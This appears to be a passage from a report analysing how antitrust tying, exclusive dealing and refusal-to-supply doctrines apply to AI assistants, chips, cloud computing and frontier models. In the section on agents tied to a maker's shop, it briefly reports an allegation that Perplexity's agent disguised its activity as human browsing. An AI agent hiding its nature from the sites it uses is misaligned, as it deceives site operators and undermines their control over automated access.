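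| Barred PC makers from automatically replacing the Windows desktop with another screen | Lawful | The replacement would have drastically altered Microsoft's product |
| Took its browser off the list of programs that users could uninstall, and mixed its code with that of Windows | Unlawful | It discouraged PC makers from adding a rival browser, and Microsoft offered no specific justification |
| Opened its own browser for certain tasks even if the user had chosen another | No liability | The government did not rebut Microsoft's technical reasons |
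| Gave its browser away and paid internet providers to sign up users | Lawful | An attractive price is normal competition |
| Made exclusive deals with 14 of the top 15 internet access providers in North America | Unlawful | They blocked the other cheap way to distribute a browser |
| Used the threat of cancelling Office for the Mac to get an exclusive browser deal with Apple | Unlawful | The deal kept rival browsers off another operating system, with no justification |

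The ruling on uninstalling depended on PC makers' costs. A computer with two browsers confused some novices, who then called the maker's support line. If PC makers could have removed Internet Explorer, some might have installed Navigator alone. Because they could not, adding Navigator meant paying to test and support both. Netscape could still mail out disks or offer downloads, but the court held that blocking the efficient ways to distribute Navigator was enough.

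The tying claim raised a different problem, because the separate-demand test is based on what customers bought before two products were combined, and the first firm to combine them nearly always fails it. The first carmaker to build in a starter motor would have appeared to be tying, because drivers were still buying starters separately. Operating-system makers with no market power also included browsers, which suggested that customers benefited. Software developers benefited too, since they could rely on the browser's components being on every computer. No earlier Supreme Court case had involved products technologically integrated in this way.

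The appeals court therefore ordered a rule-of-reason analysis, but only for ties between platform software and complementary software functions. The government later dropped the claim, so no court decided whether the browser was an illegal tie. The appeals court still held that much of the same conduct unlawfully protected the Windows monopoly. A plaintiff that challenges a built-in AI assistant might do better to claim that the platform is protecting its monopoly in this way, if it can show that independent assistants threaten the platform as Navigator threatened Windows. An assistant that books flights and sends messages on any device could be such a threat, because its users would have less reason to care which phone they own.

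### Google's conditions for Android phones

In 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its contracts for Android phones. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) and PPC Land's *Google loses efficiency test defense as EU court backs 4.1 billion euro* (2026) describe them, the contracts contained four restrictions:

- From January 2011, a phone maker that wanted the Play Store, Google's app store, had to pre-install Google Search.
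- From August 2012, it also had to pre-install Google's browser, Chrome.
- It could not sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved.
- Google shared advertising revenue with phone makers and mobile networks that agreed not to pre-install a competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

The first two restrictions were ties. They bound phone makers directly, but phone owners could still download another search app. The Commission argued that few would, because people tend to keep the apps that come with a phone. This "status quo bias" gave Google an advantage that rivals could not match through downloads, and it protected Google's revenue from search advertising.

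In 2022, the EU's General Court annulled the finding on the revenue-sharing deals, partly because of errors in the Commission's economic analysis, and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026.

Google argued that the Commission should have applied the as-efficient-competitor test to determine whether a rival with the same costs could have withstood the conduct. The Court held that the test is not always necessary. Macfarlanes' *Google Android*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the test suits conduct that courts can assess by comparing prices and costs. It makes little sense in a market where network effects and entry barriers may stop an equally efficient rival from emerging.

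The Commission also did not have to reconstruct what would have happened without the ties. It could consider them together with the revenue-sharing deals, even though it had failed to prove that one group of those deals was abusive. This mattered because the contracts reinforced each other, with the ties putting Google Search on phones and the payments keeping competitors off them. Between 2011 and 2016, revenue-sharing deals of one type or another covered more than half of the Android devices sold in the European Economic Area.

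Google said the penalty punished innovation, according to DW. It had also argued that people used its search engine because it was better. The Court replied that Google had not shown that quality and user preferences alone explained users' behaviour. That reasonably answers whether the ties could harm competition, but not how many users Google would have kept without them. A rival claiming damages would still have to estimate that number.

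### Is an assistant a product or a feature?

An AI assistant in a messaging app seems to be a separate product from the app itself. Millions of people use ChatGPT or Claude without a messaging service, and several developers offered their assistants inside WhatsApp before Meta banned them. This is good evidence of separate demand, as requests for particular anesthesiologists were in *Jefferson Parish*.

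Office software is a harder case because "assistant" covers several kinds of tool. A button that shortens a paragraph resembles a spell checker, which the *Microsoft* court cited as an example of a function that people benefit from having built in. An assistant that searches a company's files, drafts reports and answers general questions competes with products that companies buy separately. A plaintiff should therefore define the tied product as the general assistant, excluding the small writing aids.

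Separate demand is easy to show on phones, because people download assistants from app stores. The phone maker would reply that a built-in assistant can also change settings and work across apps. That argument would be stronger if independent assistants could not do those things for technical reasons than if the phone maker had reserved the necessary connections for itself.

AI answers on a search page may fail the test for a different reason. In *Times-Picayune* (1953), a publisher sold advertising in its morning and evening newspapers only as a package. The Supreme Court found no tie because advertisers regarded the readers of both papers as the same product. If people regard an AI answer as another way of getting search results, a search engine that adds one has improved its product, and the tying claim fails. Evidence that people use both answer services and search engines, but for different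 tasks, would support treating them as two products.

### Coercion when the assistant is free

Meta AI is free for WhatsApp's users, and they can ignore it. The Italian investigation concerns how Meta presents the assistant. ICLE reports that the authority objected to its prominent position and its place in WhatsApp's search bar. Users could not remove it from the screen. The authority also worried that Meta could train its models on users' conversations with the assistant, so that WhatsApp's huge user base would help Meta improve the assistant as well as distribute it.

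American law makes coercion hard to prove here. In *Jefferson Parish*, the Supreme Court did not consider patients coerced if they had no preference between anesthesiologists. By the same reasoning, if a person would accept any assistant and uses Meta's because it is there, Meta has not coerced them. The Court also said that a tie takes no sales from competitors if the buyer would not otherwise have bought the tied product from anyone.

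Suppose a messaging service has 100 million users. Without a built-in assistant, 40 million would use no assistant, 35 million would choose the messaging company's own and 25 million would choose a rival's. The company then builds its assistant into the app, and 15 million of those 25 million settle for it. Rivals have lost 15 million of the 60 million people who wanted an assistant, or 25%. If half of the 40 million also start using the built-in assistant, it gains another 20 million users, none of them taken from rivals. A plaintiff who counted everyone who used the built-in assistant would therefore greatly overstate the harm. The 20 million new users could still hurt rivals later if their conversations made the company's model better.

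In Europe, the coercion element is easier to satisfy because nobody can get WhatsApp without Meta AI. It does not matter much that the assistant is free. In the EU's *Microsoft* case, the General Court held that the tied product, a media player that came with Windows, benefited from the operating system's presence on almost every computer. The Commission later found that Meta had abused its position by tying Facebook Marketplace, its classified ads service, to its social network. Users could change some settings, but only through several complicated steps.

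The Italian case therefore depends mainly on whether building in Meta AI can exclude rivals. ICLE argues that the authority cannot presume this, because AI assistants are changing quickly and Meta's rivals may make up for the disadvantage with better products or other ways of reaching users. This argument is more convincing for ChatGPT, which has a large audience of its own, than for small developers such as Luzia that relied on messaging services. Since the *Google Android* judgment, the authority does not have to show that Meta could exclude an equally efficient rival, and evidence of how many users try another assistant after encountering Meta's would be more useful.

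The authority's interim order dealt with Meta's ban on rival assistants and did not require Meta to make its own assistant removable. ICLE describes the investigation as ongoing.

### xAI's claim against Apple and OpenAI

Apple built OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, into the iPhone. ICLE records that Elon Musk threatened to sue Apple for allegedly manipulating its App Store rankings in ChatGPT's favour. Musk's company xAI, which makes the rival assistant Grok, then sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. Its central complaint is that the arrangement gives ChatGPT a place in the iPhone that other assistants cannot get.

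A tying claim would have been awkward because Apple's customers do not have to use ChatGPT and can download Grok. An exclusivity claim avoids the question of whether Apple coerced them, but xAI has to prove that the arrangement actually excludes other developers and closes off enough of the market. Apple's choice of one partner is not enough by itself, just as the hospital's choice of Roux was not.

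Suppose half of all chatbot requests from phones come from iPhones, and a fifth of those go through the built-in connection. Exclusivity would then shut rivals out of 10% of phone requests, far below the 40% usually required. But the *Microsoft* court accepted that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can be unlawful at a lower share if they help preserve its monopoly. To use that argument, xAI would have to identify the monopoly that the arrangement protects and explain how a built-in Grok would have threatened it.

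### The case for integration

An assistant built into an email program can read the message its user is answering, while a separate assistant may need the user to copy the text or grant it access to the whole mailbox. Integration can also help other developers, who can use the built-in assistant's functions without having to supply their own.

Under the rule of reason, a court can look at what firms without market power do. If small office-software companies also include an assistant and offer no cheaper version without one, their customers probably prefer the package. If they sell both versions, that is evidence that many customers would rather have the choice.

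The price matters because a bundled assistant reduces what people will pay for another. Suppose the maker of a €10-a-month office suite adds an assistant, raises the price to €13, and offers no cheaper version. A customer values that assistant at €6 a month and a rival's at €8. If the suite had no assistant, the customer would pay up to €8 for the rival's. But since the customer has already paid for the built-in one, they will pay at most €2 for the rival's, which is how much more it is worth to them.

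These benefits are a better reason to include an assistant than to make it impossible to remove. Microsoft told the court that integrating its browser was efficient, but it never explained why integration required taking the browser off the list of programs users could uninstall. The maker of an AI assistant could answer the same objection by letting users turn the assistant off while leaving in place any components that other programs share.

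ICLE also argues that lasting dominance is less likely in AI than it was on earlier platforms, because one person's use of a model does little to make it more valuable to others, investors keep funding new developers, and the large platforms have not turned their data into a decisive lead over start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is stronger evidence that new firms can build good models than that they can reach users on equal terms, and unequal access to users is the problem in most tying cases.

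### An agent that uses only its maker's cloud or shop

Suppose a company sells a popular AI agent that writes software and puts it online, but only in the company's own cloud. The agent also buys household goods, but only from the company's own shop. A customer who wants to use another cloud or shop has to finish the job by hand.

Separate demand is clear in both cases, since people rented cloud servers and ordered groceries before agents could do it for them. It is less clear that the company has market power in agents. If it has 30% of a market with several good agents, the claim probably fails, as Hyde's did. The claim is stronger if the company has 65% and businesses find it costly to retrain their staff on another agent.

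The company would then say that it has simply not connected its agent to other clouds and shops, and that ordering it to do so would force it to deal with rivals. This defence is strong if each connection requires special engineering, but weak if the agent can already operate ordinary websites and the company has programmed it to reject competitors' sites. In the second case, the company has removed an ability its customers would otherwise have, much as Microsoft did when it took its browser off the list of programs users could uninstall. Rivals are not asking for help to build anything, so the claim looks much more like tying than a refusal to deal.

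The tie could have a large effect on trade without approaching the 40% that exclusive dealing usually requires. If agents arrange 30% of new cloud contracts and this company has 65% of the agents, its agent handles 19.5% of all new contracts. If a third of those customers would have chosen its cloud anyway, the tie diverts 13% of new contracts from competitors, which would probably be substantial enough for a tying claim.

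An American court would also have to choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason. The *Microsoft* exception to the per se rule covers platform software tied to complementary software functions. It might cover a cloud service, because the agent and the servers work together as one system, but it would not cover a grocery order. The company could therefore face the stricter per se rule for its shop but not for its cloud service.

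The company's best justification would be safety, because it can test its agent thoroughly on its own systems and refund mistaken orders from its own shop. Other shops may also not want the agent. ICLE notes that Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that allegedly disguised its activity as human browsing. The company cannot be blamed for failing to send orders to a shop that blocks its agent. But OpenAI lets ChatGPT users buy from Etsy, Shopify and Walmart, and Google has worked with several retailers on an open standard for purchases by agents, which suggests that an agent can handle outside shops safely.

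The company might still be allowed a tie for a limited time. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Jefferson Parish* that an earlier ruling had allowed a tie that helped a new business become established. Even if that defence had covered Roux's first contract in 1971, the Court said, it could not cover the 1976 contract, because by then Roux was willing to work at the hospital without a tie. An agent's maker could use the same argument during the first months after launch, while it is still learning how its agent fails. The argument would be much weaker if the company were still turning away competitors' websites once the agent worked reliably.

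## Whether chips, cloud and AI models meet the legal tests

A court would want proof that advanced chips, cloud computing and frontier models (the most capable models available at a given time) are bottlenecks, though people debating AI often assume they are. Following *MCI* and the European cases, it would look at who controls the input, whether a rival could replace it and at what cost, whether the owner has refused or worsened access, and whether the owner had a good reason for doing so.

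### Advanced chips

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sees the biggest risks to competition at the bottom of the supply chain, in chips, power and construction. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he called competition among language model developers "pretty ferocious" in August 2026. Market shares support his view, because Nvidia's share of AI computing power is high enough to suggest dominance in both the United States and Europe.

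A court would first have to decide whether the chips that Google and Amazon design belong in the same market as Nvidia's. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026), a law professor's case against early intervention, offers evidence that other companies can use them. OpenAI turned to Google's chips in 2025, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's for future models. Each developer also had a cloud contract with the company whose chips it chose. If other companies can usually rent these chips but not buy them, a court might separate the market for rented computing power from the market for chips sold to customers, where Nvidia's share would be higher.

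The cost of replacing Nvidia's chips comes largely from software. Many AI programs rely on CUDA, the software layer developers use to program Nvidia's processors, and need rewriting to run well on other chips. Suppose another company's chips do the same work for 20% less, and moving a developer's software to them costs $15 million. A developer that spends $500 million a year on chips would save $100 million a year and recover the cost of moving in about two months. A developer that spends $5 million a year would save $1 million a year and take 15 years to recover it.

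Only large customers can threaten to leave Nvidia. Their threat protects small customers only if Nvidia has to offer everyone similar terms. If Nvidia can charge each customer a different price, or give favoured customers more chips, a court could treat small customers as a separate market in which Nvidia has more power.

Even then, the essential facilities doctrine fits chips badly. Under *MCI*, the owner must have denied the facility to a competitor, and most of Nvidia's customers do not compete with it. Makers of rival chips or networking equipment may have the strongest complaints. They need customers who are free to buy from companies other than Nvidia, not access to Nvidia's chips, so their natural claims are tying and exclusive dealing.

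### The investigations of Nvidia

According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese-language account of a Reuters report from October 2026, the US Justice Department wants to know whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Groq is a chip start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed.

Suppose a cloud company needs 10,000 chips. Nvidia offers it 6,000, or all 10,000 if it also buys Nvidia's networking equipment. The company can refuse the equipment, but it would then be 4,000 chips short. If customers can't get enough comparable chips elsewhere, the offer looks like the coercion a tying claim requires.

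Nvidia could reply that its chips work best with its own networking equipment. That would justify recommending the equipment, or perhaps offering a discount, but it hardly explains withholding chips from a customer whose existing network works well. Nvidia could also say that it has to ration chips when they are scarce. But it could ration them by order date, or by which customers have a data centre ready, without considering what else they buy.

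Nvidia may have a reason to use allocations this way instead of raising its prices. Customers wait in line only when the price is below what some of them would pay, so a better place in line is worth money, and Nvidia can collect that money by requiring another purchase. On the single monopoly profit argument, this may be just an indirect way of charging more for chips. It becomes more harmful if rival makers of networking equipment lose the volume they need to cover their fixed costs, so investigators need sales figures from those companies as well as Nvidia's emails. The claim also depends on scarcity, because a customer who can buy as many chips as it wants has little reason to accept such terms. Stucke and Ezrachi described severe shortages in 2024.

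The Justice Department is also examining several of Nvidia's deals:

- **Groq.** Nvidia licensed the company's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reported in September that officials were asking whether Nvidia had arranged the deal this way to avoid a merger review.
- **Run:ai and SchedMD.** Run:ai makes software that gets more work out of AI chips, and SchedMD makes open-source software that schedules jobs on supercomputers. Nvidia has promised to keep SchedMD's software open.
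- **Hugging Face.** Developers use this platform to host, test and share AI models. Nvidia agreed in September to buy it for almost $13 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes the concern that Nvidia would control a key distribution point for AI.

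The Hugging Face deal matters for more than chips because open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are an important alternative for a developer that loses access to a closed model. If Nvidia owned the main place to find them, it could favour models that run best on its own hardware. Nvidia says the platform will continue to support other chip, cloud and AI suppliers, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The government can challenge a merger based on its likely effect on competition, even if no one has yet been refused access.

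The wider American investigation began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported in late October that it was still under way. In November, Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, listed it among three Justice Department inquiries that could affect Nvidia. An investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing, and many end without a lawsuit.

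France may decide sooner. Its competition authority raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 and warned in 2024 about the industry's dependence on CUDA. *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the authority's chief investigator as saying in July that the work was almost finished, but gives no date for a decision.

### Cloud computing

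No cloud company has a market share close to dominance. A plaintiff would therefore have to show either that the relevant market is much narrower, such as computing power for training very large models, or that customers committed to one cloud cannot leave it.

The best-documented test of that is OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. When OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud, Stucke and Ezrachi cited the concern that OpenAI would be "incapacitated" if Microsoft withheld it. Barnett reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI in January 2025, keeping only a right of first refusal, which it gave up in October. Barnett adds that OpenAI meanwhile signed an $11.9 billion contract with the cloud company CoreWeave and a separate one with Google, whose Gemini models compete with OpenAI's.

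So even a developer that had built its business on one cloud could add others within a year. But Microsoft agreed to these changes, so they do not show what would have happened if it had refused. OpenAI could also offer other suppliers contracts worth billions of dollars, while smaller developers had to wait months for computing time during the shortages of 2024. The US Treasury found that even the largest financial institutions had trouble negotiating contracts with cloud companies. Both problems are signs of customers' weak bargaining power, but they do not show that anyone used the cloud to exclude a rival.

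No AI start-up could reasonably duplicate a large cloud. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon were expected to spend $610 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to a Bloomberg estimate in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). But in most cases a start-up can rent from another company at a similar price instead of building its own cloud, so a claim against one cloud company would probably fail.

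Competition authorities have looked mainly at the cloud companies' investments in AI developers. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Google and Amazon to hand over information about their deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later, it published a staff report and raised concerns about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. British, German and EU authorities examined Microsoft's hiring of most of the leadership of Inflection AI, another model developer, but took no further action. The Justice Department began investigating a similar deal between Google and the chatbot company Character.AI. Barnett, whose information runs to the end of 2025, reports that inquiries into such partnerships had either stopped early or might still be open.

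Barnett defends the partnerships as a sensible division of labour in which the cloud companies supply money and computing power and the developers supply skill. OpenAI might have remained a little-known start-up without Microsoft. This is a good argument against banning such deals, but a weaker answer to complaints about particular terms, because Microsoft could have financed OpenAI without being its only cloud supplier, as the later contracts show.

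### Frontier models

Which company leads the market for AI models depends on which customers a court counts. Brookings cites estimates from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the business market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Abbott and Marar's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* gives ChatGPT a 61.3% share among consumer chatbots in December 2025. Barnett cites a figure of about 75% for the United States in the same month.

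OpenAI could therefore look like a monopolist in chatbots and a distant second in sales to businesses. The business figures are more relevant to a developer that builds on someone else's model, although they too cover more than API access. Anthropic's share in those figures is 40%, the level below which the European Commission considers dominance unlikely, and well short of the 60% used as a guide in the United States.

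Developers also have alternatives. Brookings reports that the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became much better at coding in the months before March 2026. OpenAI once led the business market but lost that lead within about two years. Customers could not have moved so quickly if switching were prohibitively expensive, although many were buying their first AI product and so were not switching.

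Open-weight models are another alternative. Brookings describes GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as similar to American models at coding and dramatically cheaper. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones. How much that gap matters depends on the product. For example, the developer of a coding tool might have to choose between a closed model that costs $4 per task and succeeds 70% of the time and an open-weight model that costs 50 cents and succeeds 60% of the time.

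| Cost of each failed task | Extra cost of failures per 100 tasks | Saving on the model per 100 tasks | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $300 | $350 | Open-weight model |
| $50 | $500 | $350 | Closed model |

The open-weight model is a good substitute when a programmer can fix a failure quickly, but a poor one when failures are expensive. A developer whose customers refuse to use Chinese models cannot switch to it. Brookings notes that start-ups welcome these models but that large companies' own developers rarely use them.

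Building a new model is not realistic for most of these firms. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its low costs, is thought to have spent about $500 million on development and infrastructure. Barnett takes the $98.7 billion invested in independent model developers as a sign that entrants can raise capital, but it is also a sign of how much they need. As with the cloud, though, a firm that can rent an equally good model from someone else has little need to build one, so an essential facilities claim would fail.

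### The Windsurf cut-off

Windsurf made a popular coding tool that ran partly on Anthropic's Claude models. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's direct access to Claude. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also selling its own coding tool, Claude Code, launched that February, to the same kinds of customers.

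In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026), Ramzanali, who directs AI policy research at Vanderbilt University, and Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, call Anthropic's refusal to supply Windsurf a "kill switch" that a dominant supplier used against a downstream competitor. The refusal and the conflict of interest are clear. Dominance is much harder to show, because Anthropic had at most two fifths of the business market and Windsurf could offer its users models from OpenAI or Google.

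The cut-off could still provide unusually good evidence about whether Claude is replaceable. A plaintiff could compare Windsurf's subscriptions before and after the cut-off with those of Cursor, a competing tool that still offered Claude. Small losses at both, such as 3% of customers at Windsurf and 2% at Cursor, would suggest that programmers regarded other models as good enough. If Windsurf lost 40% while Cursor grew, a court would have reason to think that coding tools needed Claude in particular, whatever its share of the wider market. The plaintiff would have to separate the effect of losing Claude from the effect of customers' worries about the takeover.

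Anthropic's stated reason concerned Windsurf's future owner, which is reason enough for a firm without market power. If Anthropic were dominant, it would have to explain what harm it expected, such as OpenAI learning how Claude responds to programmers' requests and using this to improve its own models. It would also have to explain why it acted before any sale was complete.

Anthropic has refused two other companies for reasons closer to that one. In August 2025, it cut off OpenAI itself, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the models on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, whose staff had been using Claude through Cursor while developing their own model.

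OpenAI and xAI have weaker cases than Windsurf because they already had their own models and were using a competitor's to improve them. Windsurf had built a different product and needed only a model to run it on, which makes its exclusion closer to what Erik Hovenkamp calls a secondary refusal. In Europe, under *Android Auto*, Windsurf would also not have to prove that Claude was indispensable, because Anthropic built its API for outside developers. It would still have to prove that Anthropic was dominant.

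### What the providers' terms forbid

The three leading providers all restrict competing uses in their contracts, but not to the same extent. These are the clauses that Brookings quoted in March 2026:

| Provider | What the clause forbids | Does it cover a competing app? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Using its services to build a competing product or service, including to train competing models, or to resell the services, unless it expressly approves | Yes, as worded |
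| Google | Using its services to develop models that compete with them | No, only competing models |
| OpenAI | Using its models' output to develop competing models | No, only competing models |

Brookings concludes that every major provider has an explicit policy that lets it disconnect competing app developers, but the quoted clauses support this only for Anthropic. A company that builds a legal assistant on Claude could break Anthropic's clause, but a company that builds one on Gemini does not break Google's, even if Google later launches its own.

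Anthropic has not enforced its clause against everyone it covers. Cursor competes directly with Claude Code and was still one of Anthropic's best customers in early 2026. That helps Cursor for now, but it means an investor deciding whether to fund a start-up that relies on Claude cannot know which products Anthropic will tolerate in two years.

Providers have a good argument for restricting the training of rival models. A competitor can collect millions of answers from a leading model and train its own on them, at a fraction of what the original cost to develop. If anyone could do this, developing the original would be less profitable. Stucke and Ezrachi object that such restrictions let start-ups disrupt every industry except the providers' own. But the restrictions can be narrower. An earlier version of OpenAI's terms let customers use ChatGPT's output to develop models that sort or classify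 data, as long as they did not distribute those models.

Anthropic's ban on competing products is harder to defend on this ground. A legal assistant that sends questions to Claude and displays the answers does not copy the model, and Anthropic earns a fee on each request. A ban on training models on Claude's answers would protect Anthropic's investment just as well.

Open-weight models do not entirely avoid the problem, because their licences can contain similar terms. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, forbade developers to use the model's output to train any model outside the Llama family.

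Similar restrictions would be hard to challenge under antitrust law even if all the providers enforced them. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which together hold nearly 90% of the business market, each decided independently to cut off the same medical start-up. Section 1 would not apply without an agreement between them, and Section 2 would not apply if none had monopoly power or a realistic prospect of getting it. Article 102 would apply only if the three were collectively dominant, which their market shares alone would not prove.

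### How strong the rivalry is

Ramzanali and Wheeler base their argument on that kind of dependence. Nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class at Y Combinator, a start-up programme, were built around AI, and nearly all of them relied on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare these models to railways and telephone networks, and would bar providers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality.

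Stucke and Ezrachi worry more about what happens once developers rely on a platform. They compare the large platforms to a Venus flytrap, which attracts insects with sweet sap and then closes. In their account, Google offered Android openly until most of the world's phones ran on it, then imposed restrictive terms on phone makers and developers. AI providers could do the same, because each request sent through an API may help improve the model, and the model may learn particular customers' preferences, both of which would make leaving harder over time.

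The main evidence against this so far is that the lead in the business market has changed hands, which would be unlikely if customers were firmly locked in. But the flytrap argument is about a later stage, and models that remember years of a customer's work could be much harder to leave than those of 2025.

Barnett denies that the industry is heading towards monopoly. Every layer has more than one supplier, most partnerships are not exclusive, and free models put pressure on paid ones. Technology companies that seemed secure have also lost their lead before. Nokia's operating system, for example, fell from 37% of phones in early 2009 to 4% five years later.

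However, a firm can be dominant even in a market with several suppliers, as Nvidia's position shows. Nokia's loss to Android shows that a leader can fall quickly, but the firm that replaces it may become dominant and abuse that position, as Android's owner, Google, did.

Abbott and Marar, of the free-market Mercatus Center, argue that data is not a barrier to entry, because developers can collect it from the internet, license it or generate it artificially. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had produced models better than GPT-4, which had been far ahead of its rivals in September 2023. This is strong evidence that a lead in model quality is hard to keep. But ChatGPT still had more than 60% of chatbot use a year later, so catching up on quality did not bring rivals a similar share of users.

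The disagreement about barriers is partly about definitions. Abbott and Marar count a cost as a barrier to entry only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be under a remedy. The European Commission, which assesses dominance before it assesses conduct, could find a company dominant because others can't obtain its data, even if forcing it to share would do more harm than good.

Both sides can cite Ribera, the EU's competition chief. The headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (September 2026) seems to support Barnett, but the article's summary adds that Ribera raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. The same month, RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026) reported her view that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI, even if they cause conflict with other countries.

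Application developers depend heavily on a small group of model providers, as Ramzanali and Wheeler say, but Barnett's evidence suggests that most could replace any one of them. Antitrust law deals mainly with dependence on a single firm, so Barnett has the stronger legal argument about models on the available evidence. Ramzanali and Wheeler therefore ask for new legislation.

### Safety as a reason to refuse

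A provider may also withhold a model because it is dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic, citing a leap in its new model's ability to hack, gave the model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. On 9 June, it released a model of the same class to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

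The law can allow a provider to refuse access for safety reasons. The fourth *MCI* element excuses an owner with a valid reason to refuse, and *Android Auto* allows a platform to protect its security. But a dominant provider could also use safety as an excuse to exclude rivals, and a judge cannot tell from a press release whether the safety concern is real.

The provider should first present evidence of the danger, preferably from tests it ran before deciding whom to admit. Outside reviews also help. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This supports a restriction, but probably a temporary one, because withholding the model will protect the public much less once other companies sell models that are just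 as good at hacking.

A court would then look at how the provider chose who got access. Suppose 40 security companies apply for a restricted model, and all of them meet the provider's published requirements for staff, record-keeping and protection against theft. The provider admits 24 of the 30 companies that don't compete with it (80%), but only two of the ten that do (20%). Unless the provider can point to a difference in risk between the two groups, the likelier explanation is that it turned companies away because they were competitors.

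The provider should also have considered milder measures, such as filtering dangerous requests, verifying customers' identities or limiting how much they can use the model. A rival could point to Claude Fable 5 and argue that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview with similar safeguards in April. Anthropic could answer that it needed the two months to build and test them. The November pause partly supports that answer, because it suggests that Anthropic did not consider its filters good enough for the next models. But if a provider restricted a model for a year without trying to develop safeguards, its claim to have had no alternative would be much weaker.

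How a provider treats its own products may be the most revealing evidence. If a model is too dangerous for outside coding tools, it is probably too dangerous for the provider's own coding tool, unless that tool has protections the others lack and could not add. The November pause applies to general release, so it should also keep new models out of the products Anthropic sells to the public. Anthropic can still use them internally, though it said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. That wait limits its head start but does not remove it.

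By these standards, the restriction on Mythos Preview looks much more like a genuine safety measure than the Windsurf cut-off does. Anthropic identified a specific danger, an outside group partly confirmed it, and a public version followed within about two months. A rival would still want to see how Anthropic selected the organisations. Anthropic's stated reason for cutting off Windsurf concerned who might own the company, not what its users might do with Claude.

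The ban on competing products also fails as a safety rule, because it depends on whether a product competes with Anthropic's rather than on whether it is dangerous. It covers a harmless tool for summarising contracts if Anthropic sells one too.

Judges should be cautious about overruling a provider on how dangerous a model is, because if they wrongly order its release, nobody can undo any attacks that follow. They can be stricter when reviewing the provider's decisions about who gets access, because requiring it to apply the same rules to competitors as to everyone else does not make it accept more risk.

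If several providers agreed to withhold similar models or refuse the same customers, they would also have to defend an agreement between competitors under Section 1, which a provider acting alone would not. According to Law360, a senior American official said in September 2026 that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

### The three inputs compared

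A plaintiff must prove every element of a claim for the same input. The table compares the evidence up to late 2026 with the elements of a refusal claim and lists the claim that looks most promising for each input.

| | Advanced chips | Cloud computing | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm has market power | Probably met. Nvidia has more than 60% of computing power. | Unmet. The largest share is 26%. | Unmet in the US and uncertain in the EU. Anthropic had 40% of the business market at the end of 2025. |
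| Rivals cannot practically replace the input | Uncertain. Large customers can move more easily than small ones. | Unmet for large developers, uncertain for small ones. | Unmet for most applications. Uncertain where failures are costly or customers reject Chinese models. |
| The owner refused or worsened access | Uncertain. The Justice Department is asking about chip allocations. | Unmet. The inquiries have mostly concerned partnerships. | Met for Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI. |
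| The owner had no legitimate reason | Uncertain. Scarcity explains rationing, but not a condition to buy other products. | Uncertain. It would depend on the refusal. | Uncertain. Anthropic's reason was weakest for Windsurf and strongest for Mythos Preview. |
| Most promising claim | Tying chips to networking equipment | None at present | A European refusal claim, if one provider becomes dominant |

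## What courts order after a violation, and how well it works

When a court finds that a company has unlawfully used a bottleneck, it must decide what the company has to do about it. A structural remedy changes who owns what, for example by requiring a railway to sell its bridge. A conduct remedy lets the railway keep the bridge but sets rules for how it treats other railways. With either remedy, American courts want to do more than stop the unlawful conduct. The Department of Justice (2026), describing a ruling against Google, says that a court must also try to end the monopoly, prevent practices likely to bring it back and deny the company what it gained.

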